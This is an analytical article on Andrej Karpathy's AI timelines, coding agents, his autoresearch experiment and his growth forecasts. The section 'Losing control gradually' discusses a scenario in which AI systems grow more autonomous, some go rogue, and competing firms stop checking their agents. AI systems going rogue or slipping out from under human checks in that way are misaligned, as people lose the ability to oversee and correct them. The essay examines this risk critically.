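Much of Karpathy's intuition comes from self-driving cars. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was close. More than ten years later, he still didn't consider the problem solved. He calls the lesson a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each additional nine takes the same amount of work. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three. At that rate, going from a 90% demo to a 99.999% product would take about seven to ten years. Karpathy didn't do this calculation,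 but the result is close to his estimate of a decade.

Patel objected that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which LLMs already have, and that copying software is far cheaper than building cars. Karpathy agreed about the cost, but he thought LLMs still had many gaps and that a mistake in serious software could do as much harm as one on the road, for example by leaking millions of people's Social Security numbers.

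Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. One chief executive wrote on X that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. But Karpathy told Patel that he was optimistic about the technology and doubted that companies were building too much computing capacity.

### Will progress speed up?

When Dwarkesh Patel asked on his podcast what models would look like in ten years, Karpathy looked back ten years and expected a similar amount of change. He described rebuilding a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Using 33 years of better algorithms, he halved its errors, but to improve it further he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He took this to mean that everything has to improve together, with no single factor dominating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in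 *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's ten-year forecast assumes AI will not progress any faster than before.

Mowshowitz replied that companies were investing far more than in 2015, and that AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so more as it improved. He found it "rather crazy" to expect 2025–2035 to resemble 2015–2025. He also thought a lab could make up for slow progress on one factor by spending more on the others.

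Karpathy made the comparison to answer a question about neural network design, not to estimate when AGI would arrive, so the objection doesn't directly refute his forecast. But an average over 15 years of experience has the same weakness, because AI didn't do much of the research in any of those years.

Mowshowitz also noted that the forecast covers both useful agents and full AGI. A decade seemed to him "an eternity" for useful agents, but less strange for full AGI.

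### The reversal on coding agents

In October, Karpathy said the industry was pretending that agents' code was amazing when it was "slop". Two months later, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he was calling agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Ma reported that Karpathy had been writing about 80% of his code himself and leaving the rest to agents, but noticed in December that the proportions had reversed. By March 2026, he thought he hadn't typed a line of code since December.

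Karpathy described the change at the AI Ascent conference on 20 April 2026 (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He said he had some time off in December and noticed that the newest models' code "just came out fine". He kept asking for more, and it kept coming out fine, until he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected any.

In October, Karpathy said that agents fell short of an intern, but in April he said that they were "kind of like these intern entities". By his own test, agents had taken about six months to make the progress he had expected to take ten years, at least in programming.

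He probably used the word more loosely the second time, because these interns still needed a person to make design decisions and catch strange mistakes. One agent, working on his app for illustrating restaurant menus, matched payments to accounts by email address, so customers who paid with a different address would not have received their credits. Leading models also advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he needed to wash his car.

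Karpathy argued that models do best on tasks where labs can check the answers automatically and care enough to train for them, such as code and maths. If he is right, fast progress in programming is only weak evidence of equally fast progress in other work. Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looked.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent work on AI research, the task he had thought agents were worst at. He gave it the training code for a small nanochat model and left it running for about two days. The agent would change the code, train the model for a fixed time, and check the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. A change was worth keeping if the loss fell.

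Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. About 97% of its attempts therefore failed, but failures waste little time when each experiment is short and nobody has to wait for it.

The best of 700 results will include some that were only lucky, so Karpathy checked the 20 changes by applying them all to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), this model had 24 layers instead of 12, and the time it took to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. Lucky results would mostly not have carried over to the larger model. The gain is also more impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, and he said on No Priors that the agent found better settings than he had.

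Five months earlier, he had found agents of little use on this same project. The new task was easier in one important way, because the agent could check a number to see whether each change had worked. There is no such number for whether new code fits a program's design.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that also search automatically for better model designs and settings. Those methods mostly try random or evolutionary variations, whereas Karpathy's agent could read research, form a hypothesis and write arbitrary code. He called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison". His approach is more flexible, but someone would have to test both methods with the same code and computing budget to find out how much that helps.

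Kahn also explained why this was not quite recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. The agent was improving a different, much weaker model. A faster nanochat can't replace the agent, so the gains don't feed back into the research.

Karpathy expects the frontier labs to go further, which he called "the final boss battle". He predicted that groups of agents would tune small models and test the best ideas on larger ones, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He acknowledged that this would be much more complex at a lab, since his agent worked on only 630 lines of code, but he considered the rest "just engineering".

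### The forecast in late 2026

On the available record, Karpathy has not publicly revised his date for AGI. At AI Ascent he said that "everything is automatable" eventually, but he did not say when. When he announced in May that he was joining Anthropic, he called the next few years formative, which is consistent with either a short or a long timeline.

As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the October forecast was too slow by years for programming. AGI requires much more, because Karpathy's definition covers every economically valuable task, including physical work. He considers leaving out physical work "a pretty major concession", and guessed that work a person could do entirely from home is only 10% to 20% of the economy. Mowshowitz thought this was too low and cited a McKinsey estimate that 31% of American workers did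 knowledge work in 2010. Programming is a small part of the total by either figure.

Karpathy named call centres as the place to look for early automation. The work is digital and repetitive, each call is short, and an agent needs little context beyond a database and the caller. Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, who would also supervise teams of AIs. He thought some companies might cut staff and then have to rehire.

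For that reason, he would wait a year or two before drawing strong conclusions from any cuts. Patel said there was evidence that companies adopting AI were already rehiring people, though he was talking about companies in general, not call centres.

### Losing control gradually

Karpathy told Patel that the most likely outcome was a "gradual loss of control and understanding of what's happening". He expected people to build AI into more of society while fewer of them understood it.

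Patel replied that control and understanding are different, and that the president of the United States, for example, has far more power than understanding. Karpathy accepted this but said he expected people to lose both. He imagined many AI systems competing and becoming more autonomous, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Most of the systems would be acting for somebody, and those people might still control them, but society as a whole would no longer get the outcomes it wanted.

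Suppose several rival firms let AI agents negotiate their contracts. A firm whose staff check every decision will be slower than one whose staff don't, so each firm has a reason to stop checking. Any firm could switch its agents off, but it would lose business to the others. No one is then really in charge of the result, even though the agents haven't seized power and neither has anyone else.

Karpathy gave little support for calling his scenario the most likely outcome. He described it as the kind of thing he would write in a science fiction novel and said he didn't know what such a world would look like. He gave no probability and didn't explain why governments or companies would fail to correct the problem.

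Karpathy's own experience with agents is a small example of how people lose understanding. By April 2026 he was trusting agents more and more, and had forgotten programming details he used to know. Programmers have given up this kind of knowledge before without much harm, since few read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, but compilers are much more reliable than the agent that mixed up the email addresses. Karpathy still wanted to understand the design himself, and quoted a post saying that "you can't outsource your understanding".

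The scenario is also in tension with his wish for more frontier labs. More labs would make it harder for two or three companies to decide everything, but they would also add competitors, and in his scenario competition causes the loss of control.

### Growth at 2% a year

Karpathy does not expect AI to change the rate of economic growth. When Patel asked whether AGI would cause an intelligence explosion, he said yes, but called it "business as usual" because the world had been in one for decades. People have long used compilers, search engines and code editors to build better tools. He had looked for signs of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and found none, because both spread so slowly that growth stayed near 2% a year. He expects the same with AI.

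An economy that grows 2% a year is 22% larger after a decade. At 20% a year, which Patel thinks AGI could produce, it is more than six times as large.

Patel argued that AGI would differ from earlier inventions because it would be labour itself. Billions of AI workers could start companies and invent products, as billions of talented people would. He cited Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of people ready to work. He also said growth had sped up before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution.

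Karpathy answered that computers were labour too. They took over information processing that people used to do for a living, he said, and growth stayed the same. He thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a "God in a box", when real systems would do some things, fail at others and spread gradually. On the Industrial Revolution, he was suspicious of the early records but said he had no strong opinion. He was willing to be convinced, but Patel's view did not match his intuition.

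Patel's historical point is stronger, because it doesn't require a sudden jump. As he said, no single invention explains the Industrial Revolution, yet growth became about ten times faster. His city examples are weaker, since Hong Kong and Shenzhen could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere, and the richest economies have nobody to catch up with.

Karpathy's comparison with computers works well for partial automation. When a machine does half a job, the person doing the other half limits how much gets done. But AGI, as he defines it, could do the other half too. His 2% forecast is therefore plausible for the years before AGI and much harder to believe afterwards.

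### Speeding up AI research with AI

Karpathy's job at Anthropic, using Claude to speed up pretraining research, fits awkwardly with "business as usual". By the reasoning he gave Patel, Claude is one more tool for engineers, like Google Search. But autoresearch decided what to try next, which a search engine leaves to the researcher. If people no longer have to choose each experiment, the pace of research depends much more on how many experiments a lab's chips can run. At Anthropic, a better Claude could also help with the next round of research.

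This could still be compatible with 2% growth if companies take years to put the results to use, but it is harder to reconcile with the ten-year timeline. Mowshowitz complained that Karpathy had given too little weight to AI speeding up AI research, and seven months after the interview Karpathy took a job working on that. If he succeeds, AGI should come sooner than his past experience suggests.

Karpathy doesn't appear to have said anything new in public about AI risk since he joined Anthropic. The review by henry of his first 68 days there mentions his praise for Claude Tag, which brings Claude into the workplace chat program Slack, but no remarks on risk. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reported that on 8 September several other current and former Anthropic employees publicly warned about the dangers of the company's models. One former employee said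 AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Anthropic evidently lets employees express some alarm in public, since current employees joined in. But Karpathy's silence is hard to interpret, because he had argued in March that people at labs feel pressure over what they say even when nobody forbids it. He may feel that pressure himself, or he may have nothing to add to what he told Patel.
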